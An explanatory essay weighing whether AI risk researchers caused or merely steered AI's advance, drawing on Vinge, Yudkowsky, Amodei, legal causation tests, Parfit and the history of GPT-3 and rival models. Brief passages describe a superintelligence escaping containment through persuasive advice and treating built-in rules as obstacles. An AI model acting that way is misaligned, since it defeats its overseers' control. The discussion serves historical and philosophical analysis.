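# Do people who study AI risk cause the trends they warn about, or only try to steer them?

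## The claim and where it came from

People who study the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often say that the technology is coming anyway and that they are only trying to steer it toward a good outcome. Critics answer that these people's warnings, research and companies helped create the technology or made it arrive sooner. The question is more than thirty years old, but the dispute has intensified since some of the people who warn about AI began to run the companies that build it.

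Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he wrote of progress in AI, "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it." Sam Altman, who runs the rival company OpenAI, wrote in a post on 3 February 2023 that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on AI risk, had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" (reprinted in the newsletter Smoking Robot, 2023).

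### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, unlike a chess program, which can do only one thing. The systems people argue about today are mostly large language models, which learn to predict text by training on enormous amounts of it. Companies then train these models further into assistants and agents such as ChatGPT and Claude.

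Much of the vocabulary is older than these models. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed every person at all intellectual work would also design better machines than people can. Those machines would design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". The *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), keeps Good's term for the feedback loop. It borrows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of the loop's product, a superintelligence, as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field.

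The singularity is the predicted point at which machines surpass human intelligence and change becomes too fast or too strange to foresee. In *Singularitarian FAQ*, an early guide for enthusiasts, Gordon Worley gave a simple example of how it might happen. An AI designs a processor twice as fast as its own and moves onto it. Now thinking twice as fast, it designs the next one in half the time, and so on. If the first redesign takes a year, the second takes six months and the third takes three, and the endless series fits within two years. This let Worley define the singularity as the time when technology progresses "infinitely fast". The example only works if each doubling is no harder than the one before, and Worley gave no reason to think so.

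Capabilities research makes AI systems able to do more. Safety research aims to make them do what people intend and cause less harm, and the part that deals with a system's aims is called alignment. These labels describe the purpose of the work, and a single piece of research can make systems both more capable and safer.

"People who study AI risk", or risk researchers for short, include at least five groups, and a conclusion about one may not apply to the others. Writers and theorists like Yudkowsky publish arguments, so they influence AI development through readers who act on them. Technical safety researchers work on the models themselves, and a method that makes a model more obedient may also make it a better product. Testers and forecasters, such as the evaluation group METR, measure what models can do and publish the results, which one reader may take as a warning and another as a target.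 Founders and staff of companies that began for safety reasons build advanced models, so they clearly contribute to AI's advance, but people disagree about whether others would have made the same progress just as fast. Funders act through the people and organizations they pay. Some people belong to several groups at once (Amodei has done safety research and founded a company), which is one reason arguments on this subject so often shift from one kind of work to another.

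### Vinge's question

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, posed the choice between stopping and steering in nearly its modern form in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993), a paper he presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium that March. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He then asked whether anyone could avoid this and, if not, "can events be guided so that we may survive?"

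Vinge thought the singularity might prove impossible, but that if it could happen, it would. Most participants at a 1992 workshop on thinking machines estimated that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years, but a minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believed. If so, the computers of the day might have been ten billion times less powerful than the brain, and hardware progress could stall before closing the gap. Vinge argued that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that forbids such advances merely ensures that someone else gets them first. He expected this to hold even if every government understood the threat and was terrified of it.

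He was equally doubtful about containment. A mind that ran a million times faster than its keepers would have years of its own time to come up with helpful advice that would also set it free. Built-in rules would fail because rules strict enough to work would make the machine less able, and competition would favour machines without them. AI companies have the same argument about racing today.

Vinge still thought people could influence what happened, because "we are the initiators". He wrote that small things trigger even the largest avalanche, and that people are free to set the initial conditions so that events go in less harmful ways, though he admitted that the right nudge might not be obvious. He seems not to have noticed that the image is awkward for his argument, since the push that directs an avalanche also sets it off. His practical proposals also combined steering with moving forward.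 He recommended work on "intelligence amplification", meaning computers that extend human minds, through projects such as chess tournaments for joint human and machine teams, better decision-support software, and the internet as a combined human and machine tool. He did not want less money for AI, and he described these projects as another way to advance toward the singularity.

Vinge did not ask whether people like him made the singularity more likely, or made it come sooner, by describing it. By "we" he meant humanity at large and its competitive nature. But the idea did win people over. Worley credited this paper with sparking thought about the singularity, and Yudkowsky has quoted the paragraph in an earlier Vinge book where he first saw the word.

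### The people who wanted it soon

Some of those recruits wanted to take an active part. According to *Singularitarianism*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, an online forum where many risk researchers write, Mark Plus coined the word "singularitarian", which at first meant anyone who advocated the idea that technology would cause a singularity. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) narrowed it to "one who acts to increase the chance of a Singularity", which excluded people who merely expected one.

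He also wrote that humanity's best chance of survival lay in "creating the Singularity as fast as possible". His main reason was that somebody would eventually build either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and he preferred the superintelligence to come first because a mind can at least have a conscience. He expected nanotechnology (machines built atom by atom) to lead to a short global war, and he spoke of accelerating AI research to beat that deadline. He also argued that delay would condemn people then alive to die of old age, and that the coercion needed to enforce it would drive the work into secret, probably into the hands of rogue states or terrorists.

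Much as he feared nanotechnology, Yudkowsky opposed banning it. He thought that a ban would shift the research elsewhere, that a law against one technology would prepare the ground for laws against AI, and that nobody, himself included, knew enough to pick which technologies to stop. Trying to navigate the future by suppressing technologies, he wrote, is "like trying to steer a car by shooting out the tires". Like Amodei with his bus, he was talking about steering a vehicle that he did not expect to stop, but the Yudkowsky of 2000 was also openly trying to speed it up.

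His belief that superintelligence was unavoidable did not contradict this, because it concerned the very long run. He argued that if humanity lasted another thousand years, someone would build it whatever the safeguards. That left the date open, and his programme assumed that people could change it, since otherwise there would be no point in hurrying AI along. Even if superintelligence is certain to come, some people's work could bring it decades earlier. Anyone who says today that risk researchers are only steering therefore has to believe that AI would have developed at about the same speed without them, not just that it was coming anyway.

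Worley's guide has the same combination, stated even more plainly. He described a singularitarian as someone who "advocates and works to produce the Singularity". He wrote that singularitarians thought the event was inevitable, so they emphasized making it safe. He also wrote that research into it "both brings it closer and makes it safer", and that they wanted it as soon and as safely as possible because it would save millions of lives. He thought an AI built at the time would carry a high risk of disaster, but expected the risk to fall within a few years. Through the guide, he hoped to find people who could help program a "seed AI", a first system able to improve itself. He asked readers who were frightened by the prospect not to block the effort and to work on safe versions of the technology.

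Members of the earliest organised group said they meant to make superintelligence happen sooner, not just steer it. Their manifesto is good evidence of what its author wanted, but not that the group succeeded. Still, it would be wrong to say that people who worry about superintelligence have only ever tried to guide it.

The worry grew gradually out of the enthusiasm. When Yudkowsky revised the *Principles* in April 2001, he wrote that he had once been sure a superintelligent mind would be super-ethical. He still thought this probable, but he no longer assumed that such ethics would look like kindness to humans. By then he had begun to write about "Friendly AI", a superintelligence designed to stay good for humanity. The Singularity Institute, which he had looked forward to creating in the *Principles*, made the same shift and eventually renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute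 (MIRI).

By 2013 the institute's account differed greatly from its founder's. MIRI no longer treated an intelligence explosion as certain, because nuclear war, an asteroid, a stable totalitarian state or hidden technical obstacles might prevent it. It also held that an explosion would be good only if somebody made it so. A machine told to maximise human happiness might rewire people to be happiest sitting quietly in jars, and one with almost any other goal might take the resources that keep people alive. Adding rules on top would almost certainly fail, because a superintelligence would treat them as obstacles. MIRI now put safety ahead of speed, but its remedy was still to build a machine. It set out Yudkowsky's proposal for a seed AI that would work out what humanity would want if it knew more and thought faster, and would use the answer to set the aims of a superintelligence.

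### Early critics

Mike Treder, then managing director of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, was himself a transhumanist (someone who favours using technology to go beyond human limits). But in *Singing the Singularity*, Treder (2009) attacked the singularitarian belief that the singularity is "possible and desirable". He wrote that it showed a lack of rigour to insist that so uncertain an event must happen, and that it was imprudent to call it good when its supporters admitted they could not foresee it. He disliked the wish to hasten it, which reminded him of Christian millenarians and gave people an excuse to neglect poverty and disease. He called the claim that a few very clever people could manage the singularity so that it turned out friendly "hopelessly hubristic", and thought it invited people to bypass democracy and regulation.

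Treder expected some discontinuity driven by intelligence before the end of the century and thought people should look for ways to influence it for the better. But he doubted that anyone could keep complete control, and he distrusted the group that had put itself forward to steer it.

Defenders of the institute replied under the article that he had relied on a declaration Yudkowsky wrote as a teenager and had since disowned, and that none of them assumed the singularity would be good. They had a point about the institute's own views. Another reader answered that this hardly mattered, because far more people had learned of the idea from the inventor Ray Kurzweil's popular books than from the institute's discussions, and most of those fans simply wanted the singularity to happen. This reply is more troublesome, because if an idea affects events through the people who hear it, qualifications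 that only a small group hears do little to change its effect.

Michael Anissimov, who was on the institute's paid staff in 2009, had a rougher exchange with the bloggers of The New Atlantis, a journal about technology and society. He had asked his readers to give at least 5 per cent of their income, or to find a job, through a network for reducing existential risk. The next day he answered an essay in which the novelist Charles Stross doubted the singularity and suggested reasons to regulate AI research heavily. Anissimov wrote that governments would not stop "us", because if one country shut the work down, it would move to another, and added, "Just because you don't want it doesn't mean that we won't build it." One of the bloggers compared this to Marx's communism, as a goal that nobody can describe and that soon justifies any means. A blog post seems weak evidence for that comparison,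 particularly one that included the words "within reason". But in two days Anissimov had both asked for money to reduce the risk and promised to build self-improving AI over other people's objections. He evidently saw no conflict, since he wanted a good singularity and thought that his side would build it carefully.

In another post, bloggers at The New Atlantis challenged the idea of inevitability. Malware had infected Anissimov's website, and a blogger with a computer science degree used the episode to argue that nobody could guarantee the behaviour of software as complex as a friendly AI. The bloggers disagreed on whether a singularity would happen but agreed that it depended on human choices. They quoted the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who had called the myth of inevitability "a powerful tranquilizer of the conscience" because it relieves believers of responsibility. This is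 a fair reason to ask for evidence from people who find the belief convenient, though it proves nothing about AI's actual pace, since a comforting belief may still be true.

### The claim today

The same dispute now involves much more powerful parties. In January 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed an essay by Amodei in *On The Adolescence of Technology*. He objected that Amodei affirmed his commitment to racing and ruled out doing much about it because others would go ahead regardless. Here the inevitability of AI is used as a reason for a particular company to build it. In September, after Amodei had called for a slower pace, Outlook India put the critics' charge in the title of an article, *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, insisted that "[n]othing about the AI future is inevitable", since regulation decides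 which uses of a technology are profitable. He also pointed out that Amodei, who was asking for restraint, ran the company that was winning.

Amodei's position has changed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he argued that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models were then too weak to teach anyone much about the dangers of strong ones. Now, he wrote, companies must improve capabilities more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he added that the task was to "not only steer in the right direction, but also slow down". He still thought a full stop was neither feasible nor desirable. He described Anthropic's purpose as making the overall risk from AI lower than it would be if the company did not exist, chiefly by setting standards that rivals would feel pressure to match. He conceded that this works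 best when the company is in the lead, and that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

All of this is hard to reconcile with the April 2025 claim that we can steer the AI bus but can't stop it. If governments and companies acting together can govern the pace of AI, then the forces behind it are too powerful only for any one company acting alone, which is a weaker and more believable claim of inevitability.

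There is no canonical statement of the steering claim. Amodei's sentence about the bus comes closest, but it leaves out a step. Reconstructed in full, the argument runs:

1. AI would have advanced about as fast without the people who discuss and study its risks.
2. What these people say and do adds little to its speed.
3. Their work can change how AI turns out.

Conclusion: people who discuss or study AI risk do not cause AI's advance, but try to influence how it goes.

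The first premise is that money, computer chips, rival companies and rival states would have carried AI forward at the same rate without the risk researchers. Another is that the researchers' own actions added little to that rate. The first can be true when the other is false. A safety researcher may speed AI up considerably by inventing something that makes it much more useful, even though a dozen other laboratories were months from inventing the same thing.

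The premise that risk researchers add little to the trends tends to go unstated, and Amodei's remark about accelerating the field counts against it, at least for companies. Anyone who also believes that these researchers can change the outcome has to explain why a group with enough influence to alter where AI ends up has too little to alter how fast it gets there. One possible explanation is that a small team can choose the safeguards on a model, while how soon the model arrives depends on far larger sums of money.

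But direction and speed are not always separate. In 2025, Amodei described a race between the power of AI models and interpretability, the study of what goes on inside them. He hoped interpretability would mature before the models became overwhelmingly strong. If the outcome depends on which comes first, a risk researcher who speeds up both by the same number of months may have gained nothing, and one who mostly speeds up the models has made things worse while trying to steer.

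## What it means to cause a trend rather than steer it

A person can change whether a technology arrives, when it arrives, or what form it takes. Steering usually means changing the form. Somebody who persuades a company to test its models for dangerous abilities, or to add safeguards before release, has changed what the public gets, so steering is a kind of causing. People who say they are only steering must therefore mean that they have a large effect on the form AI takes, little effect on when it arrives, and no effect on whether it arrives. Because this claim is about degree, it may be true of only some risk researchers.

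Whether a system arrives, when it arrives and what form it takes also affect one another. A long enough delay is hard to tell from prevention, and a system that arrives early may take a worse form because nobody has had time to prepare.

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom doubted that anyone could control whether a technology arrives. He argued that if a technology is feasible and commercially valuable, a ban will probably fail, because the world has many independent powers and little surveillance. He was most confident of this for technologies that need no rare materials or large factories. The most advanced AI now needs huge data centres and specialised chips, so his argument may apply less well to it than to the software of 2002. He thought people could affect how fast technologies develop and perhaps the order in which they arrive. He added that the extent of this power depends on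 who "we" are. What governments could do is therefore weak evidence of what a single researcher has done.

### But-for causes and sufficient sets

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, the dominant explicit test of causation in English and American law is the "but-for" test. A court asks whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act. If so, the act was not a cause. People who argue about AI use the same idea when they talk about a counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without a given person, group or act.

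To test whether an act caused an outcome, we ask what would have happened without the act, which is often hard to answer. Suppose someone destroys the life preserver on a tugboat, and later a crewman falls overboard and drowns. To know whether the missing life preserver made a difference, we would have to know whether anyone would have thought to throw it, and thrown it far enough and in time. We would also have to decide what would have happened in place of the act, since heavy seas might have destroyed the life preserver anyway. Similarly, we can't say definitely how fast AI would have advanced without OpenAI until we specify what its founders and engineers would have done instead. AI might have advanced about as fast if they had all gone to Google, but perhaps not if they had gone into medicine.

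The but-for test also counts too many things as causes. England might not have defeated the Spanish Armada without Scottish timber or Henry VIII's obesity, but few historians would list either as a cause. Similarly, a chain of influence from Vinge's 1993 paper to a present-day AI company would show very little by itself.

In other cases the but-for test identifies too few causes. Suppose two fires, each big enough to burn down a house, join and burn it down together. The house would still have burned if only one of the fires had existed, so under the test neither fire caused the damage. Courts reject this conclusion as absurd. The loss was overdetermined, meaning it had more than one sufficient cause.

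The best-known repair comes from the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré and the legal scholar Richard Wright. *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law* traces Wright's 1985 version to a largely identical test of Hart and Honoré's and to the work of the philosopher J. L. Mackie. Wright defined a cause as a necessary element of a sufficient set (NESS). For example, one of the fires, dry timber and the absence of a fire brigade would together have been enough to destroy the house. Without that fire, the remaining conditions in the set would not have been enough, so the fire was a cause. This holds even though another set, containing the other fire, would also have been enough, and the same reasoning makes the other fire a cause.

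Wright (2021), in *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes*, reports that academics generally accept his test for causation and that courts increasingly do once they know of it, though he is not a neutral judge of its success. He also separates the question of what caused an outcome from the questions of who is responsible and who must pay. People arguing about AI often treat these as one question.

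Suppose lab A reaches a result in 2026 that lab B, working independently, would have reached in 2027. This resembles a case in which one fire burns down a house before a second fire gets there. On the NESS test, the first fire caused the destruction. The second did not, because one of the conditions it needed, a standing house, was missing. Likewise, lab A produced the result that the world actually got. But if A had never existed, the world would have had the same result a year later, so A made a difference only to the date.

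Critics say that people who feared AI went ahead and built it, and defenders reply that others would have built it anyway. Both may be right, because the two sides are often arguing about different questions: who built AI, and what difference their involvement made. The second question matters more for the steering claim, because that claim's first premise is about how fast AI would have advanced without these people.

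Even so, "it was coming anyway" is a weaker defence than it sounds. To deal with cases like the two successive fires, courts have supplemented the but-for test with the rule that "causes must accelerate their effects". A person who makes an event happen earlier counts as its cause, but one who only delays it does not. Under this rule, a campaigner who gets a company to postpone a model from March to June has not caused the June release, though without her it would not have happened in June. A lab that brings a model forward by a year has caused its release, even if the model was certain to come eventually. How much this matters depends on whether that year was a small or large part of the time people had left to prepare.

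Writers affect AI through other people's decisions, and those decisions may break the causal chain. English and American courts sometimes hold that a later person's free and culpable act breaks the chain from an earlier person's act. One condition is that the later person did not get the motive from the earlier person. If an essay about dangerous AI gave an engineer her reason for founding an AI company, then by this standard her free choice does not stop the essay from being a cause of what her company built. If she wanted to found it anyway and quoted the essay to investors, the case for calling the essay a cause is much weaker.

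### When many people each contribute a little

Thousands of people work on AI, and nearly all of them could say that their own contribution makes no difference. The philosopher Derek Parfit examined this excuse in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined that X and Y shoot a man at the same moment, and that either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither makes the man worse off, given what the other does, but Parfit thought it absurd to conclude that neither acts wrongly. He argued that an act that harms nobody by itself may be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm.

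This needs a limit, or everybody would belong to every harmful group. Fred Astaire had nothing to do with the man's death, even though the man would have lived if X, Y and Astaire had all acted differently. Parfit therefore counted only the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. If ten labs could each build a dangerous system by the same date, the smallest group is all ten, and a lab founded for safety belongs to it as much as the others do. A philosopher who wrote about the danger doesn't belong to it, unless the labs would not have existed without that writing.

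In other cases each act does make a difference, but one too small to notice. Parfit imagined a thousand torturers who each press a button that very slightly increases the pain of a thousand victims. No victim can feel the effect of any one button, yet together the torturers cause severe pain. Similarly, suppose that a thousand engineers each make an AI system arrive nine hours sooner. None of them would notice the change, but together they would make it arrive a little over a year sooner.

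Parfit later changed his explanation, but not his verdict on the torturers. In *What We Together Do*, an unfinished draft, Parfit (1988) wrote that "we never need to appeal to these effects", meaning the effects of what groups do together. He now thought the effects of single acts were enough, because a tiny effect on each of a great many people can add up to a large one. Where an outcome really is overdetermined, he judged people by what they had reason to believe and why they acted. On this view, the gunmen act wrongly if neither knows about the other, because each expects to kill a man who would otherwise live.

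The later view is easier to apply to AI because it leads us to ask how much time each person's work saved. The answer depends on how contributions combine. In another of Parfit's examples, people pour pints of water into a cart for wounded men in a desert. Each pint gives the men more to drink until the cart is full, and after that, adding a pint only makes one overflow. Parfit also allowed for cases in between, where each addition does some good but less than the one before. AI research is probably one of these, since the thousandth engineer on a problem is likely to save some time, but less than the tenth. Safety research may have diminishing returns too.

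The 1988 draft also shows how a backup can be less independent than it looks. If the gunmen agree beforehand to shoot, and neither would do so without the other's agreement, the death is overdetermined when they fire but was not when they agreed, because either could have prevented both shots by refusing. A similar problem can arise between competing labs without any agreement. If A builds quickly because B does, and B builds quickly because A does, then without A, B might have been slower too. A cannot then use B's 2027 date to show that its own work saved only a year. People who say that somebody else would have done it need to name somebody whose plans did not depend on theirs.

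### Differential development

If the date matters because of what people manage to do before it, the order in which technologies arrive may matter more than the overall pace. Bostrom's 2002 paper introduced the term "differential technological development" for slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of other technologies. He wanted defences against nanotechnology weapons in place before many independent powers had such weapons, and vaccines and protective gear to come before biological weapons. If an advance helped attack and defence equally, he considered it neutral for security unless a country he thought responsible had made it.

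*Differential technology development* (2022), by Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, restated the principle in terms of relative timing. Governments and funders would delay technologies that add to risk and bring forward three kinds that reduce it: defences, safety technologies, and safer substitutes. Society already does something like this when it favours low-emission technologies. The principle requires people to foresee what a technology will do and to change when it arrives, and Sandbrink and colleagues concluded that both are sometimes possible.

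The strongest case for steering is probably that research can speed up AI but speed up safety more. If a researcher brings a dangerous model forward by six months and a safety method forward by two years, the method gains eighteen months relative to the model.

But people disagree about which technologies are dangerous. In the same section of the 2002 paper, Bostrom argued that it was desirable to develop superintelligence early. He accepted that it was dangerous, but thought humanity would have to face that danger eventually, and that a superintelligence could help with other threats such as nanotechnology. Yudkowsky had given much the same reason for haste two years earlier. So a reader who applied the principle in 2002 as Bostrom did would have had a reason to speed up AI development.

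*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about relying on faster defensive technology, because the defences would have to work in every relevant domain, including against all weapons of mass destruction. According to the paper, they might still prevent some of the harm.

### An invented break-even calculation

To compare safety gained with time lost, we need to measure both in the same unit. Nobody can point to the particular catastrophe that a safety method prevented, so the unit has to be a change in the chance of catastrophe. Similarly, when nobody can prove that a harm would not have happened without the defendant's act, courts sometimes ask instead whether the harm would have been as likely without it.

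All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that a piece of safety work cuts the chance of catastrophe by 2 percentage points, but also makes AI more capable and so brings dangerous systems forward. Each month of lost preparation adds 0.1 point to the risk. If m is the number of months of acceleration, then:

net change in risk = 0.1 × m − 2 percentage points

The work leaves the risk unchanged if it speeds AI up by 20 months. At 12 months, the lost time adds 1.2 points, and the work still lowers the risk by 0.8 point overall. At 30 months, the lost time adds 3 points, and the work raises the risk by 1 point overall, even though the safety method works as well as its inventors promised.

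The weakest assumption is that every lost month does the same harm. Amodei's view that 2023 was too early for a useful pause implies that some months are worth much more than others. Suppose instead that each of the first 12 lost months does 0.05 point of harm, and each later month does 0.3 point because it takes away time when people could be studying powerful systems. The break-even point then falls from 20 months to just under 17.

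| Acceleration | Net change in risk at a constant monthly cost | Net change in risk at a rising monthly cost |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | −0.8 point | −1.4 points |
| 20 months | 0 | +1.0 point |
| 30 months | +1.0 point | +4.0 points |

If each additional month lost does more harm than the one before, a small acceleration looks better than it would if every month did equal harm, and a large one looks much worse. Two people could therefore agree on the value of the safety work and on how many months were lost, and still disagree about whether the work did any good.

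The harm done by a month of acceleration also depends on what happens to safeguards in the meantime. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) compares the time between important new capabilities reaching users with the time people need to assess them and respond. Even when capabilities arrive faster than people can respond, the gap between capability and control need not widen, because existing restrictions may already cover the new behaviour, or a company may hold a model back until its safeguards are ready. The gap widens when capability grows faster than control, so a month of acceleration does the most harm when the work speeds up capability alone.

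The harm from each month of acceleration could even be negative. In 2000, Yudkowsky wanted superintelligence to arrive before nanotechnology, so in his view every month of acceleration reduced the danger. By the formula, he should have hurried even if the safety work had been worth nothing.

### The consistency test

Anyone who discounts the harm a person did because others would have done the same thing anyway must also discount the good that person claims to have done.

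This rule follows from Parfit's definitions of benefit and harm, which both compare the results of an act with what would have happened otherwise. He described a rescuer who can save either one person's life or another person's arm. If the rescuer doesn't save the life, somebody else certainly will, but nobody else can save the arm. Parfit concluded that the rescuer should save the arm, because the first person will live either way.

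Suppose a lab invents a training method that makes models both safer and more useful, and critics accuse the lab of speeding up the race. The lab replies that its rivals would have found the same method within three months. If the harm per month is constant, as in the invented example, this limits the harm to 0.3 point. But the lab can no longer claim the full 2 points of safety, because without the lab the world would have had the same method three months later. If nothing dangerous would have happened in those three months, the safety benefit is close to zero and the lab has made things slightly worse.

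The benefit and the harm do not have to be equal. If the lab could show that its rivals would otherwise have found a method that made models just as useful but less safe, it could fairly claim a large benefit and a small harm. To show this, it would need evidence about what those particular rivals were doing.

Critics and defenders of an AI company both have to judge its harms and benefits by the same standard. Someone who blames a company for building a dangerous system, whether or not others would have built it, cannot then dismiss the company's safeguards because others would have added them. When Amodei judges Anthropic by comparison with a world in which it does not exist, he also has to count any months by which it has sped up its rivals relative to that world.

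## Would AI have advanced as fast without them?

Nobody can rerun the last fifteen years without the people who worried about AI. The next best evidence is what people with no particular fear of AI were doing at the time, and they were doing a lot of work on it.

### What was already under way

In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, trained a deep neural network (a program with many layers of simple units that learns from examples) on two graphics cards made for video games. It won that year's main image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and much of the field soon switched to the same method. In 2017 eight researchers, most of them at Google, published the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. They wanted better machine translation and a network they could train on many chips at once. Fear of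 AI doesn't seem to have driven either group. Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and Hinton became one of the best-known people to warn about AI, but both happened after the 2012 work and so can't explain it.

Computing was also getting cheaper, at first for reasons that had little to do with AI. Gamers had paid to develop the graphics cards that Krizhevsky used. Moore's law is the long-standing pattern in which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Under that pattern, a small company will later be able to afford a calculation that only a giant one can afford today.

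Governments had their own motives for supporting AI. *Drivers of large language model diffusion* (Ben Cottier, 2022) notes that three laboratories sponsored by the Chinese government had supplied money and computing for AI projects, and that French research agencies had given €3 million in support to train an open model called BLOOM.

According to Richard Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026), AI investment accounted for 39 per cent of real economic growth in the United States in the first nine months of 2025, and five technology companies now spend more on capital projects than the world invests in producing oil and natural gas. Ngo used to work at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind and then at OpenAI, and has become a critic of both. His figures show how strong the commercial motive is today, but he also counts the launch of ChatGPT among the most accelerating events in the history of AI, because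 it drew many billions of dollars into the field. The figures are therefore poor evidence that the commercial motive would have been as strong without ChatGPT.

### Why a short lag proves little

Defenders of the first premise can also point out how closely AI companies follow one another. OpenAI published GPT-3, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT, in May 2020. According to Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, which summarizes the project that includes Cottier's study, DeepMind produced the first better model, Gopher, only seven months later. An equally good model that outsiders could obtain and run, Meta's OPT-175B, came 23 months after GPT-3.

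Some later gaps were smaller. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models into a single score. According to *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a 2026 forum post, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone could download, was one point behind Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on this index in July 2024. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open model that reasoned step by step, about four months after OpenAI previewed its first model of that kind. In July 2025, Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, matched OpenAI's o3.

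These gaps are good evidence for the first premise only if the followers' plans didn't depend on the leader's. For Gopher, there is good evidence that they partly depended on them.

Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher, moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019. DeepMind's most senior people then hoped to reach AGI through agents that learn by trial and error, often in virtual worlds, and paid little attention to OpenAI's early language models. Ngo quotes Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine*, which credits Irving's arrival with tipping the company towards language models. Irving knew that OpenAI had unreleased models more than ten times larger than GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3. He couldn't say so openly, but he urged his new colleagues to do better, and in 2020 he and Jack Rae started work on Gopher. Irving told Cottier that DeepMind had begun scaling up before GPT-3 came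 out, because he and others wanted large models for alignment research, but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push".

Irving, a safety researcher from OpenAI, helped start the DeepMind project that produced Gopher, the model that seems to show GPT-3 was dispensable. The seven-month gap between the two models is therefore almost no evidence of when DeepMind would have built Gopher without either OpenAI or Irving.

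Other developers borrowed more openly. The chip company Nvidia based a model heavily on GPT-2 and wrote a set of tools, called Megatron-LM, to train it. Meta, the Israeli company AI21 Labs and two groups of volunteers and academics then used those tools to build their own large models. Cottier calls this a "diffusion cascade", in which each developer's published work fills a gap for the next.

Knowing that scaling worked may have helped other labs more than anything else they could borrow. In a companion piece, *Publication decisions for large language models*, Cottier estimated that if OpenAI had published its training code for GPT-3, Meta would have finished OPT-175B only two weeks sooner, and EleutherAI, a smaller group, would have saved two months. His best guess was that knowing about GPT-3 sped up work on large language models at DeepMind and Google by six months. These estimates are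 consistent with each other, though they are one researcher's judgements about different companies. An experienced team can write its own code, but it may not spend millions of dollars on a huge model until somebody else has shown that such models work.

A short lag therefore shows that a lead doesn't last long once rivals know what to aim for. But the first premise depends on how long rivals would have taken to start aiming for it on their own.

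### Hao's argument and Ngo's reply

The journalist Karen Hao thinks the race to build bigger models might never have started without OpenAI. In *Empire of AI* (2025), a history of the company, she argues that only OpenAI combined billionaire backing, an unusual ideology and Altman's talent for raising money. In a passage that Ngo quotes, she writes that the enormous cost of its models and the race to make them bigger "could only ever have arisen from the one place it actually did".

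Her argument is mainly about the form AI took, and she does not claim that useful AI needed OpenAI. IE University's *How AI Companies Became Empires* describes her comparison of AI development to crossing a forest, where one route bulldozes straight through, another winds around the trees, and both reach the far side. She also told Drilled, a climate news outlet, that the destructive path of ever larger and more commercial AI was not inevitable.

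Ngo disagrees with her claim that only OpenAI could have produced large language models, and thinks she doesn't take Moore's law seriously enough. As chips get cheaper, more organisations can afford to try building a large model, and eventually one of them will. This is a good argument that large language models would have arrived without OpenAI, but it is much less useful for estimating when, as a rough calculation shows.

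By Cottier's figures, training GPT-3 took about ten times as much computation as the trend for language models at the time. Suppose the price of computing halves every two years, and a developer with an ordinary 2020 budget waits until it can afford to train GPT-3. A tenfold fall in price takes about 3.3 halvings, or a little over six and a half years, so the developer would train the model around the beginning of 2027. In practice budgets were rising quickly, so the wait would have been much shorter. But budgets rise because people decide to raise them, and we can't predict from Moore's law who would have made that decision or when.

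Google's record suggests that it might have made a model like GPT-3 fairly soon. According to the data Cottier used, Google's 2016 translation system took more than 300 times as much computation as the trend at the time. In January 2020, four months before GPT-3, Google announced a chatbot called Meena that had taken more than a third as much computation as GPT-3 would. Google was already training systems of this size for translation and conversation, so it was not far from building GPT-3, and Hao's "only ever" is too strong.

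On the other hand, Cottier thought OpenAI was first mainly because it was willing to spend the money, and a researcher who had trained large models told him it hadn't been clear to everyone that scale was the main ingredient. DeepMind's preference for virtual worlds fits that account. Hao is probably right that OpenAI affected the timing of the race, but large language models would probably have arrived without the company, as Ngo argues.

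If OpenAI made large language models arrive sooner, some of the people responsible feared AI, which matters to the claim that risk researchers only try to steer the trends they warn about. OpenAI's founders gave the dangers of AI as one of their reasons for starting it. Ngo reports that Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, led the effort to train GPT-3 on 10,000 of Nvidia's chips and argued that safety research needed more capable models.

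Ngo believes that alignment researchers played a major role in advancing AI over the past decade, so his reply to Hao doesn't make him their defender. He doesn't claim to know whether the acceleration was bad for the world overall.

### "Someone else will build it"

On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. He thought that if AI was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. The email became public years later through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

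Anthropic gives a similar reason for its own existence. In January 2026 it published a constitution for Claude, which describes the character and values it wants the model to have. The company says there that it is betting that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, having safety-focused developers at the frontier is better than leaving it to developers who care less about safety.

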